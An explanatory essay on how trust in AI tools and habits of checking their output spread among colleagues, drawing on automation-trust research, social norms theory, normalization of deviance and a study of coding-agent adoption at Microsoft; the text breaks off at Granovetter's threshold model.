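# How trust in AI tools spreads among colleagues in professional teams

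## What it means for trust in AI to pass between colleagues

Professionals who use AI tools decide many times a day how closely to check the output before acting on it, and their colleagues usually influence that decision. Suppose an insurance office uses a tool to summarize claim files. A new claims handler spends her first week beside a colleague whom the whole team respects. When the summary of a forty-page file comes up, the colleague copies it into the decision letter without reading it or opening the file. Nobody has given the newcomer any advice, but she now has an idea of how people in the office treat the tool's summaries.

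She could conclude from what she saw that the tool is accurate, that nobody gets into trouble for skipping the file, however accurate the tool is, or that thirty claims a day leave no time for reading. It matters which she concludes, because a more accurate tool, a stricter manager and a lighter caseload would each change a different belief.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust in an AI tool is a person's belief that its output is good enough to act on. Reliance is acting on the output, whatever the person believes about it. Lee and See separated the two in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the machine, and reliance as a behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the system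 on, so an operator may trust a system and still not have time to engage it. People also sometimes take advice from systems they have reservations about, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes two failures, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted for a day before running aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Automation bias, which is accepting a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny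 because it came from a machine, leads to over-reliance. It is also easier to increase people's reliance on a tool than to improve their judgment about when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on chatbots that answer health questions, cites several studies in which explanations increased reliance but did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

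A checking norm belongs to a group: it is the shared expectation about how far members must verify AI output before they use it.

In the insurance office, trust, reliance, calibration and norms can each change without the others. If the newcomer hears of a badly wrong summary at another firm, her trust may fall, but with thirty claims to close that day she goes on copying summaries, so her reliance stays the same. If the manager doubles her caseload, she may copy summaries that she used to compare with the file, though she trusts the tool no more than before. If she discovers that the tool misreads handwritten notes, she may start opening the files that contain them and stop opening an equal number of typed ones. She then accepts as many summaries unchecked as before, but with fewer mistakes among them, so only her calibration has improved. Finally, the team may agree at a Monday meeting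 that everybody must compare every summary with its file, and sincerely expect it of one another. The norm has then changed, even if nobody is following it by Wednesday.

### Three channels

Lee and See wrote that reputation and gossip affect how much people trust someone they have never dealt with. They suggested the same might be true of machines, but said very little research had examined this. Habits in how people treat an AI tool can spread between colleagues in at least three ways: juniors watch seniors, people of similar rank copy one another, and organisations set rules.

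In senior modelling, juniors learn how to treat a tool from what senior colleagues do and ask about. The idea draws on *Social Learning Theory*, in which the psychologist Albert Bandura (1971) argued that people learn most of what they do from example, because learning everything by trial and error would be slow and often dangerous. To learn this way, the observer must notice the relevant part of the behaviour, remember it, have the skills to reproduce it, and have some reason to do so. People in a group pay most attention to members whose way of doing things seems to work. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)*, a summary of the theory for students, adds that people copy someone more readily when that person resembles them and has a status they admire.

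Two of Bandura's conditions for learning by observation, noticing a behaviour and being able to reproduce it, make skipping checks on AI output easier to learn than checking. A junior can see a senior paste in a summary, but can't see that the senior read the file the evening before or knows from long experience that claims of this type are safe. Anybody can copy and paste after one demonstration, while finding the error in a plausible summary takes knowledge that a newcomer may lack. A senior can make checking visible by asking about it ("which page of the file does that date come from?"), so juniors can learn from a senior's questions as well as from actions. Bandura also distinguished learning a behaviour from performing it. Someone may learn in the first week that files can go unread and act on it only months later, under a deadline. People also learn from what happens to others, so a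 colleague's public embarrassment over an AI error could teach everyone who sees it to be more careful.

Peer imitation, in which people copy colleagues of similar rank, depends less on anyone's prestige than on how many people are doing the same thing. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people in a group are seen to do, and it works as a shortcut: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An injunctive norm is what people in a group are thought to approve or disapprove of, and it influences people through the prospect of praise or blame. After its Monday meeting, the insurance team had an injunctive norm in favour of checking, but its descriptive norm was not to check.

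Their best-known experiment, in a hospital car park, tested how people behave when what others do conflicts with what others approve of. The researchers either covered the floor with litter or swept it clean, tucked a handbill under each car's windscreen wiper, and watched whether 139 returning drivers threw it on the ground. Disapproval of littering was widespread throughout, but 41% of drivers littered in the dirty car park and 11% in the clean one. The gap was wider when an assistant first dropped a handbill in front of the driver (54% against 6%) than when the assistant only walked past (32% against 14%).

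So a person who littered in a clean place did not start a trend. Cialdini and colleagues explain this by attention: the act made drivers look at the floor, where they saw what most people did. On that account, a colleague who skips a check would look like an exception in a careful team but would confirm the custom in a careless one. The evidence that a single lapse does not spread in a careful group is weak. The fall in littering from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant, and FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which a dirty environment again mattered but even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm. Dropping a handbill among strangers also differs greatly from professional work, where colleagues remember who did what.

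An institutional rule is a written requirement, default setting or sign-off that sets how AI output is checked. For example, a software company can configure its code repository to block every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) until a second person approves it. Such a rule applies to everyone from the day it takes effect, including people who don't follow the example of senior colleagues or peers.

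The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard account of where organisations' rules come from in *The iron cage revisited* (1983). They asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, and named three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from the need to look legitimate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an organisation that does not know what to do copies one that seems to. Normative pressure, in a different sense from Cialdini's, comes from the professions, whose members bring similar training to every employer. An insurer might thus adopt a rule on checking AI summaries without evidence that the rule catches errors, because a regulator insists, because a competitor has one, or because its compliance officers all learned the same approach.

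A written rule also doesn't settle what people do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* that when organisations adopt rules to gain legitimacy, their daily work tends to diverge from their formal structure. Such a gap is not always hypocrisy. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of teaching materials on safety, says that procedures for complex work are always incomplete and that workers sometimes have to depart from them. For example, a claims handler who gets a file in a language she cannot read will have to improvise, whatever the checking rule requires.

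### How skipped checks become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the gradual version of this process the normalization of deviance. People now use the phrase for repeated departures from a rule or standard that become accepted practice because no visible harm follows. Vaughan's original case was the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, O-ring seals in a booster rocket failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

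NASA had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights for years. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes finding the same sequence repeatedly in the records. Engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and set a numerical limit on the damage they would tolerate. When the shuttle returned safely, that decision became a precedent for the next one. Managers and engineers together gradually accepted more damage than anyone had planned for.

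The popular definition leaves out Vaughan's finding that the supposed violations at NASA had followed procedure. She began by looking for misconduct and had to abandon the idea when NASA's own documents showed this. In her 1998 summary, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she writes that "no rules were violated". Instead, the engineers' view of how much damage was normal had drifted. Most flights came back with no booster damage, and when damage did occur, it seemed to have a local, fixable cause. The formal reviews did not stop the drift. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top, and the doubts were gone. In *System Effects*, Vaughan recounts that the board investigating the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, found the same pattern with foam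 debris.

When a team stops checking AI output, each uneventful result makes it easier to skip the next check, just as each uneventful shuttle flight made it easier for NASA to approve the next launch. The team is worse placed than NASA, because NASA's engineers inspected the boosters after every flight and knew about the damage, while a claims handler who never opens the file won't see the AI's errors.

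An uneventful record can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 output in 200 is wrong, that errors fall at random, and that every error eventually comes to light. A person who accepts 100 outputs unchecked then has a 61% chance (0.995 to the power 100) of meeting no errors. In a team of ten such people, about six can truthfully tell a newcomer that skipping checks never did them any harm. But the team has accepted 1,000 outputs in total, about five of them wrong, and the chance that the whole team has met no errors is below 1%.

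The experience of the six is still useful evidence. If the tool made an error in one of every 20 outputs, fewer than one person in a hundred would see 100 outputs without an error, so a clean record is good evidence that errors are not common. But it is poor evidence about rare errors, because the tool in the example produces a clean run of 100 outputs 61% of the time and a flawless tool always would. That difference is too small for a clean run to tell the two tools apart.

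Combining the ten records would give roughly the right error rate, but newcomers ask the person at the next desk or follow the majority, who have seen nothing go wrong. The assumption that every error is discovered is also generous. If only half are, nearly eight in ten people have a clean record, even though the tool is just as faulty. Someone who did send out a wrong letter also has reasons not to tell colleagues. Colleagues' experience therefore tends to understate rare errors, which encourages people to skip the check.

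The six may still be right to skip the check. If a check takes five minutes and never misses an error, finding one error takes 200 checks on average, or nearly 17 hours. That is worth the time if the error is a wrongly refused claim for a burnt-down house, but not if it is a misspelt street name. Whether to check therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, which is hard to judge for a colleague who has never seen one.

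### The spread of use and the spread of checking

Using an AI tool leaves records such as licences, log-ins and lines of code, so researchers can track how its use spreads among colleagues. Threshold models of adoption, in which each person takes up a tool once enough colleagues have, require no other data. Checking the tool's output mostly leaves no record. Two teams may take up the same agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, with limited human input) in the same month and at the same rate, yet one may read every line it writes while the other reads none. Within a team, researchers could not tell from log-ins whether people who pick up the tool from a colleague keep their own habits of scrutiny or also adopt the colleague's black boxing, which means trusting results without understanding how the tool produces them.

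Evidence that AI use spreads among colleagues does not show whether they also pick up each other's habits of checking or not checking its output. To find that out, researchers have to observe the checking itself and rule out other reasons why colleagues end up alike. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster. Careful people may choose to work with other careful people, which can look like influence. Another is a shared circumstance. If ten claims handlers all stop opening files to check the AI's output in the same week, they may have copied one another, or their caseloads may all have doubled that Monday.

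## Experiments on how colleagues change one another's trust in AI

Researchers can distinguish influence between colleagues from homophily or a shared deadline by controlling what one colleague says. If a participant's teammate is randomly assigned to praise an AI tool or complain about it, and trust in the tool then differs between the two groups, the teammate is the likely cause. Records of use, such as those on a coding agent at Microsoft, and doctors' own accounts of their colleagues' influence are weaker evidence of cause. Few researchers have run such experiments with AI. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee agreed that trust in AI depends partly on reputation and gossip, as Lee and See had suspected in 2004. But the committee's own model of trust included only two parties, while influence between colleagues involves at least two people and the AI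 they both use.

### What a teammate thinks of the AI

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Organizational Behavior*, reports two studies of teams made up of a participant, a human teammate and an AI teammate. The researchers drew on social cognitive theory, which Bandura developed from his earlier account of learning from example, to predict that employees take their view of an AI teammate partly from a human teammate they trust. In an online experiment, people with work experience judged how trustworthy an AI without a body seemed. In an observational study, the researchers recorded how far participants trusted an embodied AI in practice, when their rewards depended on their choices. In both studies, the human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's, but this link disappeared when participants saw the human teammate as less trustworthy.

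Only the experiment can support a causal claim, and only about what the experimenters varied. The observational study did not control the teammate's behaviour, and two people who watch the same machine do well may both come to trust it without paying any attention to each other. The experiment measured trust, while the observational study measured something close to reliance, because participants acted on the AI with a reward at stake. There is therefore experimental evidence about what people believe, but only correlational evidence about what they do. Neither study measured whether people checked the AI's output.

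The finding about untrustworthy teammates is based on participants' own impressions. Participants who found a teammate unreliable may have listened less closely, or may distrust people and machines in general. If the finding holds, it fits the insurance office, where the newcomer followed the example of a colleague the whole team respected. But people respect colleagues for honesty or long service, neither of which makes someone a good judge of when the tool fails.

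*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) tested whether the spread of trust shows up in language, as people reuse the words of those they work with. Researchers trained an assistant to pose as a teammate and express high, neutral or low trust in an AI while 42 participants played a resource-allocation game. Mirroring was associated with lower trust, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. The sample is small for three conditions (14 people each if the groups were equal), and reusing a colleague's words is very different from adopting their habit of checking the AI's output.

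In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI. They asked how participants reacted when a teammate, either a person or another AI, spread trust or distrust about an AI teammate. Opinions spread more readily when they came from a teammate the listener considered trustworthy, as in the experiment. Duan and colleagues report this for both trust and distrust. Interviews can show how people experience and explain this process, but they cannot measure whether trust or distrust spreads faster, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

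There is reason to expect distrust to be more persuasive than trust when errors are rare. A colleague who says "it has never let me down" offers weak evidence, since even a faulty tool will often have a clean record. Listeners can reasonably give more weight to a complaint such as "it got the date of the fire wrong", because it shows that the tool makes mistakes and tells them what to look for.

### A model of a class that discusses its AI tool

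An experiment with one teammate cannot show what happens when opinions pass around a larger group many times. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, explored this with a computer simulation of students trying to work out how good an AI assistant is. No real students took part, and the results follow from rules the researchers chose.

In the model, the assistant has a true proficiency between 0 (useless) and 1 (flawless), which the researchers usually set at 0.8. The students don't know this number, so each of them assigns probabilities to 21 possible values, for instance 60% to 0.8 and 40% to 0.3. Some students use the assistant for every assignment and others never use it, and no student switches between the two groups.

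Every round starts with an assignment. A student who used the assistant gets a score, which centres on 0.8 but varies a good deal (the standard deviation is 0.2), and updates by Bayes's theorem: the student multiplies the belief in each possible value by how probable that value made the score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A student who did the work alone learns nothing about the assistant from the score. Then the students tell one another what they believe. Where everyone trusts everyone, each student moves a quarter of the way towards the average of the others:

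new belief = own belief + 0.25 × (average belief of the others − own belief)

A student who mistrusts a classmate moves away from that classmate's belief instead.

When ten students all trusted one another, all of them reached the right value, even if only one used the assistant. Students who never used it usually settled sooner, because the ups and downs of the scores reached them in weaker form. In runs with a single user, the non-users settled after about 2,300 rounds and the user after about 10,000. When ten students all mistrusted one another, once one student held the right value, the others backed away from it. Of 9,000 simulated students in these groups, 1,479 (16%) found the right value, and all but five of those had used the assistant.

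This outcome depends on the assumption that people move away from the opinions of those they mistrust. In *You, Me, and the AI*, participants seem to have ignored teammates they mistrusted rather than moved away from their opinions, since the link disappeared but did not reverse. If the simulated students ignored one another in the same way, users would learn only from the scores, and non-users would learn nothing.

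Bu and colleagues then returned to a simulated class of trusting students and made one of them stubborn, with a fixed estimate of 0.3 for the assistant's proficiency. One other student used the assistant and kept receiving scores. Apart from the stubborn student, nobody settled on any estimate, correct or incorrect, during the simulation.

The update rule explains why. In an ordinary trusting class, the scores reduce the belief in 0.3 and nobody restores it, but the stubborn student restores some of it in every round. The other eight students have no evidence of their own. Once they agree with one another, only the user and the stubborn student can shift their beliefs. Those two have equal influence, so the eight stay halfway between them. Since the stubborn student puts 100% on 0.3, the eight keep at least 50% on it even if the user puts nothing on it.

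The user has to talk to these people after every assignment. If the tool's value can only be 0.3 or 0.8, the user starts out certain that it is 0.8, and the other nine people put the probability of 0.3 at 56% on average, then one conversation raises the user's probability of 0.3 from 0% to 14%. A typical score of 0.8 cuts that to below 1%, but the next conversation brings it back to 14%. A poor score of 0.5 is more likely from a 0.3 tool than from a 0.8 one, so it would raise the 14% to 23%, and the next conversation would raise it to 31%.

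The size of the class doesn't affect this balance. Two hundred trusting students with one user and one stubborn member would hover at the same halfway point, which agrees with earlier simulations of opinions about media bias that Bu and colleagues cite. More people with evidence would help. By the same rule, having four users instead of one would lower the remaining students' minimum belief in 0.3 from a half to a fifth, but no number of users would bring it to zero.

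A stubborn member who is right helps the group. When the researchers gave the stubborn student the correct value, non-users typically settled after 43 rounds and the user after 110. They also tested a class with a mixture of friends and rivals, in which only one student used the assistant. Every student trusted the teacher, who ignored their views and wrongly rated the assistant at 0.3. The teacher's mistake took hold most firmly in the students with the weakest links to the user. Two students who mistrusted the user, and had only one fellow student as a mutual friend, agreed with the teacher at the end of every run.

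Users in the model get a score after every assignment, an advantage that many professionals lack. A claims handler who pastes in an AI summary without opening the file gets no feedback, or gets it months later when a customer complains. That handler may use the tool every day and still resemble the model's non-users, who depend on other people for their evidence. A real team's evidence about the tool therefore depends on how many people check its output and tell their colleagues what they found. Bu and colleagues did not model checking, and the students in their model never change their habits, whatever they come to believe.

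### What it costs to admit using AI

Colleagues can pass on what they know about a tool only if they admit to using it, and several experiments suggest that admitting it hurts them. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman ran six studies of this for a paper in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person with real money at stake, according to Blizovsky (2026), who described the work in Hebrew for the science magazine *Hayadan*. The first two studies had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students.

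In one of the experiments, described in Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026), supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report knowing whether the employee had used AI, but without going by the quality of the work. In 68% of cases they trusted employees who had worked unaided, compared with 24% for those who had used AI. The gap is probably wider than it would be in an office, because a supervisor who cannot judge a report on its quality has good reason to wonder whether anybody checked it. Part of the 44-point drop may therefore be doubt about the tool rather than disapproval of the person.

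Blizovsky reports that the penalty remained when the organisation permitted AI use, but shrank until it was no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged it. This does not prove that the penalty disappeared. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even in workplaces that encourage AI, but Blizovsky's account is more specific and includes Bigman's own chart of the effect of policy.

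Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people lost others' trust when they disclosed using AI. This held for supervisors and subordinates, and for many kinds of work, from communications to analytics and art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in three of them trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann found that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate penalised users less, but still penalised them. Users lost even more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

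Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. The researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. They called the practice unusual and insincere, and they suspected her of "taking the easy route" and "not paying attention herself". ChatGPT scored the answers for these themes, and the two researchers reviewed its scores. In a separate experiment, disclosure made the user seem atypical and therefore less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust. The complaint about attention suggests that some people who hear that someone used AI assume the person didn't check its output.

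Reviewers seem to judge AI users less harshly when they can see the work. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers at a large technology company rated the same piece of Python code. Those who read that its writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower than the others did.

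*Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology*, by Gai, Hou and Tu, found that reviewers rated the writer of a piece of code as less competent when they thought the writer had used AI. Çıtak (2025) reports the figures in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. The competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, while the rating of the code itself barely changed. The drop was 0.83 points if reviewers thought the writer was a woman and 0.41 if they thought it was a man. Reviewers who did not use the company's AI assistant lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, but those who did use it showed no significant change. Users can therefore discuss the tool among themselves with fairly little risk to their reputation, but they risk seeming less competent if they mention it to someone who doesn't use it.

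The same company had installed the assistant on every engineer's machine and promoted it, yet after twelve months in 2024 only 41% of 28,698 engineers had tried it. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager for using it had adopted it, compared with 33% of those who expected a high one. Fear explains only part of the low uptake, since most engineers expected little penalty. On a seven-point scale, women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75. Not using the tool may also add to the fear, because engineers who have never used it haven't had the chance to learn that their manager doesn't mind.

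### Whether hidden use also hides checking

Workers who fear a penalty may hide their use of AI. In the Charter AI Pulse, a survey described in the International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026), 36% of people who used AI had hidden it from a manager, colleague or client, most commonly for fear of looking incompetent. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers in which mistrust of the employer also discouraged workers from being open.

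Hiding AI use is risky, as Schilke and Reimann point out in an account for the University of Arizona, because people lose more trust when they are exposed than when they admit it. Hiding it can still make sense. If exposure meant losing twice as much trust as admission, anyone whose chance of discovery was below one half would lose less trust on average by staying silent. Silence also helps to sustain the penalty, because part of the loss of trust comes from AI use seeming unusual, and it seems more unusual than it is when so many users hide it. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann remark that people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

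People who hide their use of an AI tool probably also hide how they check its output, so colleagues cannot copy their good habits. A claims handler who has told no one about the tool cannot mention that it muddles handwritten dates, or ask a colleague to look over a doubtful summary. The inference seems strongest for knowledge of the tool's particular faults, because nobody can share that knowledge without revealing where it came from.

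The argument is weaker for habits in general, because many good checks look the same whoever or whatever did the work. An engineer who runs the tests on every change sets a good example without saying who wrote the code. Hiding AI use may even make people more careful, since an obvious AI error could expose them, although they might focus on removing traces of AI and leave a wrong figure in place.

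When people hide their use of AI, they also hide bad habits, which are easier to copy than good ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI users, 50 check its output and 36 hide their use. If careful and careless users hide equally often, a newcomer sees 32 of each, the same proportions as in the whole group. If 25 careful users and 11 careless ones hide, the newcomer sees 25 careful users and 39 careless ones, and checking looks like a minority habit. It is just as possible that careless users hide more often, because they have more to be ashamed of. Concealment therefore weakens the norm of checking only if careful users hide more often than careless ones, and nobody has measured whether they do.

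Charter's survey covered 5,002 people who use AI at work. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that one in three of the managers and executives among them put AI's judgment above their own, compared with 16.3% of the other employees. Senior leaders were also more than twice as likely to prefer AI to the advice of a knowledgeable colleague, according to the International Business Times. Senior staff probably have less to fear from admitting that they use AI. If so, the AI use that juniors see comes disproportionately from the people who trust the tool most. However, the survey measured attitudes, and an executive who trusts AI may still check its output.

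An employer could test the inference by encouraging AI use in randomly chosen teams, since Meyers and colleagues found that explicit encouragement weakens the penalty. The employer would plant harmless errors in the tool's output for all teams and count the share that each team catches. Over the following months, the encouraged teams should catch a growing share of the errors if secrecy had been holding back good habits, and a smaller share if it had mainly been hiding bad ones.

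## How a coding agent spread among engineers at Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used Microsoft's logs and personnel records to follow tens of thousands of the company's engineers in early 2026, as these agents spread among them. Engineers were much more likely to try the agents if their colleagues had used them in the previous two weeks. It is harder to tell how much of that link is due to colleagues' influence, because the study did not randomly assign which colleagues used the agents.

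### The rollout

A command-line agent works in the text window where programmers type commands. Microsoft offered its engineers two such agents, Copilot CLI from its subsidiary GitHub and Claude Code from Anthropic. The engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for several years, completing lines of code and answering questions, so the study is about people who could adopt a newer form of a technology they already had.

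The researchers studied uptake of Copilot CLI only, because every engineer in their sample could have tried it, while only some divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code. They excluded two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, and anyone elsewhere who had ever held a licence for it, since an engineer who already has one agent faces a different choice. They also excluded engineers who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026, which they treat as the start of the rollout. Their records stop on 29 April. Soon afterwards, Microsoft announced that it would end most Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI, so later figures would have included people who used Copilot CLI because they had lost Claude Code.

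First use meant opening Copilot CLI, even once. Continued use meant using it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with the first use, or about half the working days. Neither measures trust. Someone can open a program out of curiosity or to please a manager without acting on anything it produces, but an engineer who comes back on five days probably relies on some of the output.

### Three kinds of exposure and a weekly model

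For each engineer in each week, the researchers looked back over the previous 14 days and measured how many colleagues had used Copilot CLI. They did this for three sets of colleagues:

- Reviewer peers are engineers with whom the person had exchanged at least three code reviews in the 13 weeks before the rollout.
- Skip-level peers are engineers who report up to the same manager's manager, so they include the person's own team and its sister teams.
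- The direct manager either had or had not used the tool.

The researchers sorted the shares of reviewer peers and skip-level peers into four bands: none, up to 10%, 10 to 25%, and more than 25%. They then fitted this equation:

logit Pr(A_iw = 1) = α_w + γ_o(i) + β·X_i + δ·S_iw

A_iw is 1 if engineer i first opens the tool in week w, and 0 otherwise. Engineers leave the data after their first use, so each week's figures cover only people who had not used the tool before that week. Pr is the probability of a first use that week. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Using the logit lets the terms on the right add up to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

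α_w has one value for each week and accounts for whatever affects everybody at once, such as a holiday or a company-wide announcement. γ_o(i) has one value for each division and accounts for lasting differences between divisions, such as how strongly their leaders promote the tool. X_i contains what the researchers knew about the engineer before the rollout: career stage, years at Microsoft, pull requests per week and days of using Copilot in the editor. S_iw contains the three measures of exposure. The researchers estimated the weights β and δ from the data, and δ is the weight on exposure to colleagues. Adding to the logit multiplies the odds, so a weight of 1.15 multiplies the odds by e to the power 1.15, or 3.16, a rise of 216%.

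In effect, the equation compares engineers in the same week and division, with similar jobs and habits, but whose colleagues differ in how much they use the tool.

### What the odds mean

An odds increase of 216% multiplies the odds by 3.16, and for rare events it multiplies the chance by nearly as much. If an engineer whose colleagues don't use the tool has a 2% chance of trying it in a given week, the odds are 0.02 divided by 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 3.16 gives odds of 0.0645, or a chance of about 6.1%. The table applies the same conversion to each kind of exposure, using the study's changes in odds and the invented 2% starting point.

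| Colleagues who used the tool in the past 14 days | Odds of first use | A 2% weekly chance becomes | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of reviewer peers | +54% | 3.0% | up by a similar amount |
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | 6.1% | +66% |
| Direct manager | +82% | 3.6% | +22% |

Small weekly differences add up over the 16 weeks of the study. A steady 2% weekly chance of trying the tool gives a 28% chance of trying it at some point, and a steady 6.1% gives 63%. The researchers entered all three exposures in one equation, so their effects on the odds multiply, and an engineer with the highest exposure of every kind would have a weekly chance of about 15% instead of 2%.

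The same rise in odds increases the chance of an event by a much smaller proportion when the event is common. If half of new users with no exposure kept using the tool, 66% higher odds would mean that 62% kept using it, and 22% higher odds would mean that 55% did. A manager's example is therefore associated with many more first tries but only slightly more lasting use.

Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used it there, about the same difference as for a manager's example. But those who had used the editor version had 12 to 15% lower odds of staying with the new tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this may be because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Junior engineers had 13 to 14% lower odds of trying the new tool than mid-level ones, and years at the company made almost no difference.

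Skip-level peers show a far stronger link than the people whose code the engineer reads, which is odd because the engineer may hardly know many of them. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. An engineer with three reviewer peers enters the top band as soon as one of them opens the tool for a minute, while in a skip-level group of 60 more than 15 people have to use it. The top band can therefore reflect anything from one colleague's curiosity to a change in how a whole department works. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), a news article on the study, suggests that engineers take use across the wider group as a sign of what the organisation values. But engineers under the same senior manager also have much else in common that could explain the link.

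### Why colleagues may adopt together without influence

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give several possible reasons for answering yes to the question "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" One friend may inspire the other to jump. The two may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met on roller coasters and share an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing, and jumping is safer than staying. Holding the first friend back will also tend to keep the other on the bridge if the cause is influence, but will make no difference if it is shared taste.

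An unrecorded shared taste is the hardest explanation to rule out, and it could easily apply at Microsoft. Suppose curiosity about new tools leads engineers both to try Copilot CLI early and to work with other curious people. Ben opens the tool in the third week, which suggests that he is curious. Ana often works with Ben, so she is probably curious too, and is more likely than average to open it in the fourth week even if she doesn't know that Ben has used it. Ben going first therefore doesn't show that he influenced her. Shalizi and Thomas showed that records of behaviour alone cannot separate shared taste from influence unless researchers make strong assumptions, or measure either the traits that drive the behaviour or the traits that bring people together. They discuss an earlier study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics and could still have missed the one that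 mattered. Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for four characteristics, as well as week and division, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate.

Homophily in the sense of choosing similar friends is probably a weaker objection for skip-level peers than for friends, because engineers don't usually choose who else reports to their manager's manager. Shared circumstances, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, are a stronger objection. Engineers under one senior manager are likely to share products, programming languages and deadlines. If the agent is good at the language they write in, they may all start using it in the same month without noticing one another's use of it. The study's strongest link is therefore with the colleagues who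 probably have the most circumstances in common, so the 216% is a poor estimate of the effect of peers' example alone.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that the link between engineers' adoption and their managers' use could reflect "implicit or explicit directives", in which case engineers were following an institutional rule rather than an example. The division term in their model controls for steady pressure on a whole division, but not for an email from a manager two levels up, which would reach exactly the people they count as skip-level peers. LeadDev's headline that mandates were not responsible goes further than the evidence, because the researchers did not measure what managers told their staff. In the same article, the psychologist Cat Hicks says that a team excited about a tool and a team afraid of looking foolish without it have identical adoption figures in the short term.

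The figures on continued use give a little evidence about whether managers were mainly telling people to try the agent. If they were, we would expect many first tries and few lasting users, and the association with a manager's use does fall from 82% for first use to 22% for continued use. But the odds of continued use were still 66% higher among engineers with many skip-level peers who used the tool, and the link with reviewer peers hardly weakened. Software engineering researcher Daniel Russo therefore slightly oversimplifies in telling LeadDev that "trying is social; staying is about fit".

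Microsoft could have come closer to an answer by training randomly chosen engineers early and comparing their colleagues with the colleagues of engineers who had to wait. Shared tastes and deadlines would not differ systematically between the two groups of colleagues.

### Thresholds and cascades

If colleagues do influence one another, a small difference between two teams could grow into a large one. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, connects the Microsoft result with a model that explains how. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered choices between two options whose costs or benefits depend on how many other people choose each. Joining a riot is his main example, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also lists strikes, migration and the adoption of new inventions. A person's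 threshold is the share of the group who must act before that person does. The whole process then follows from one equation:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

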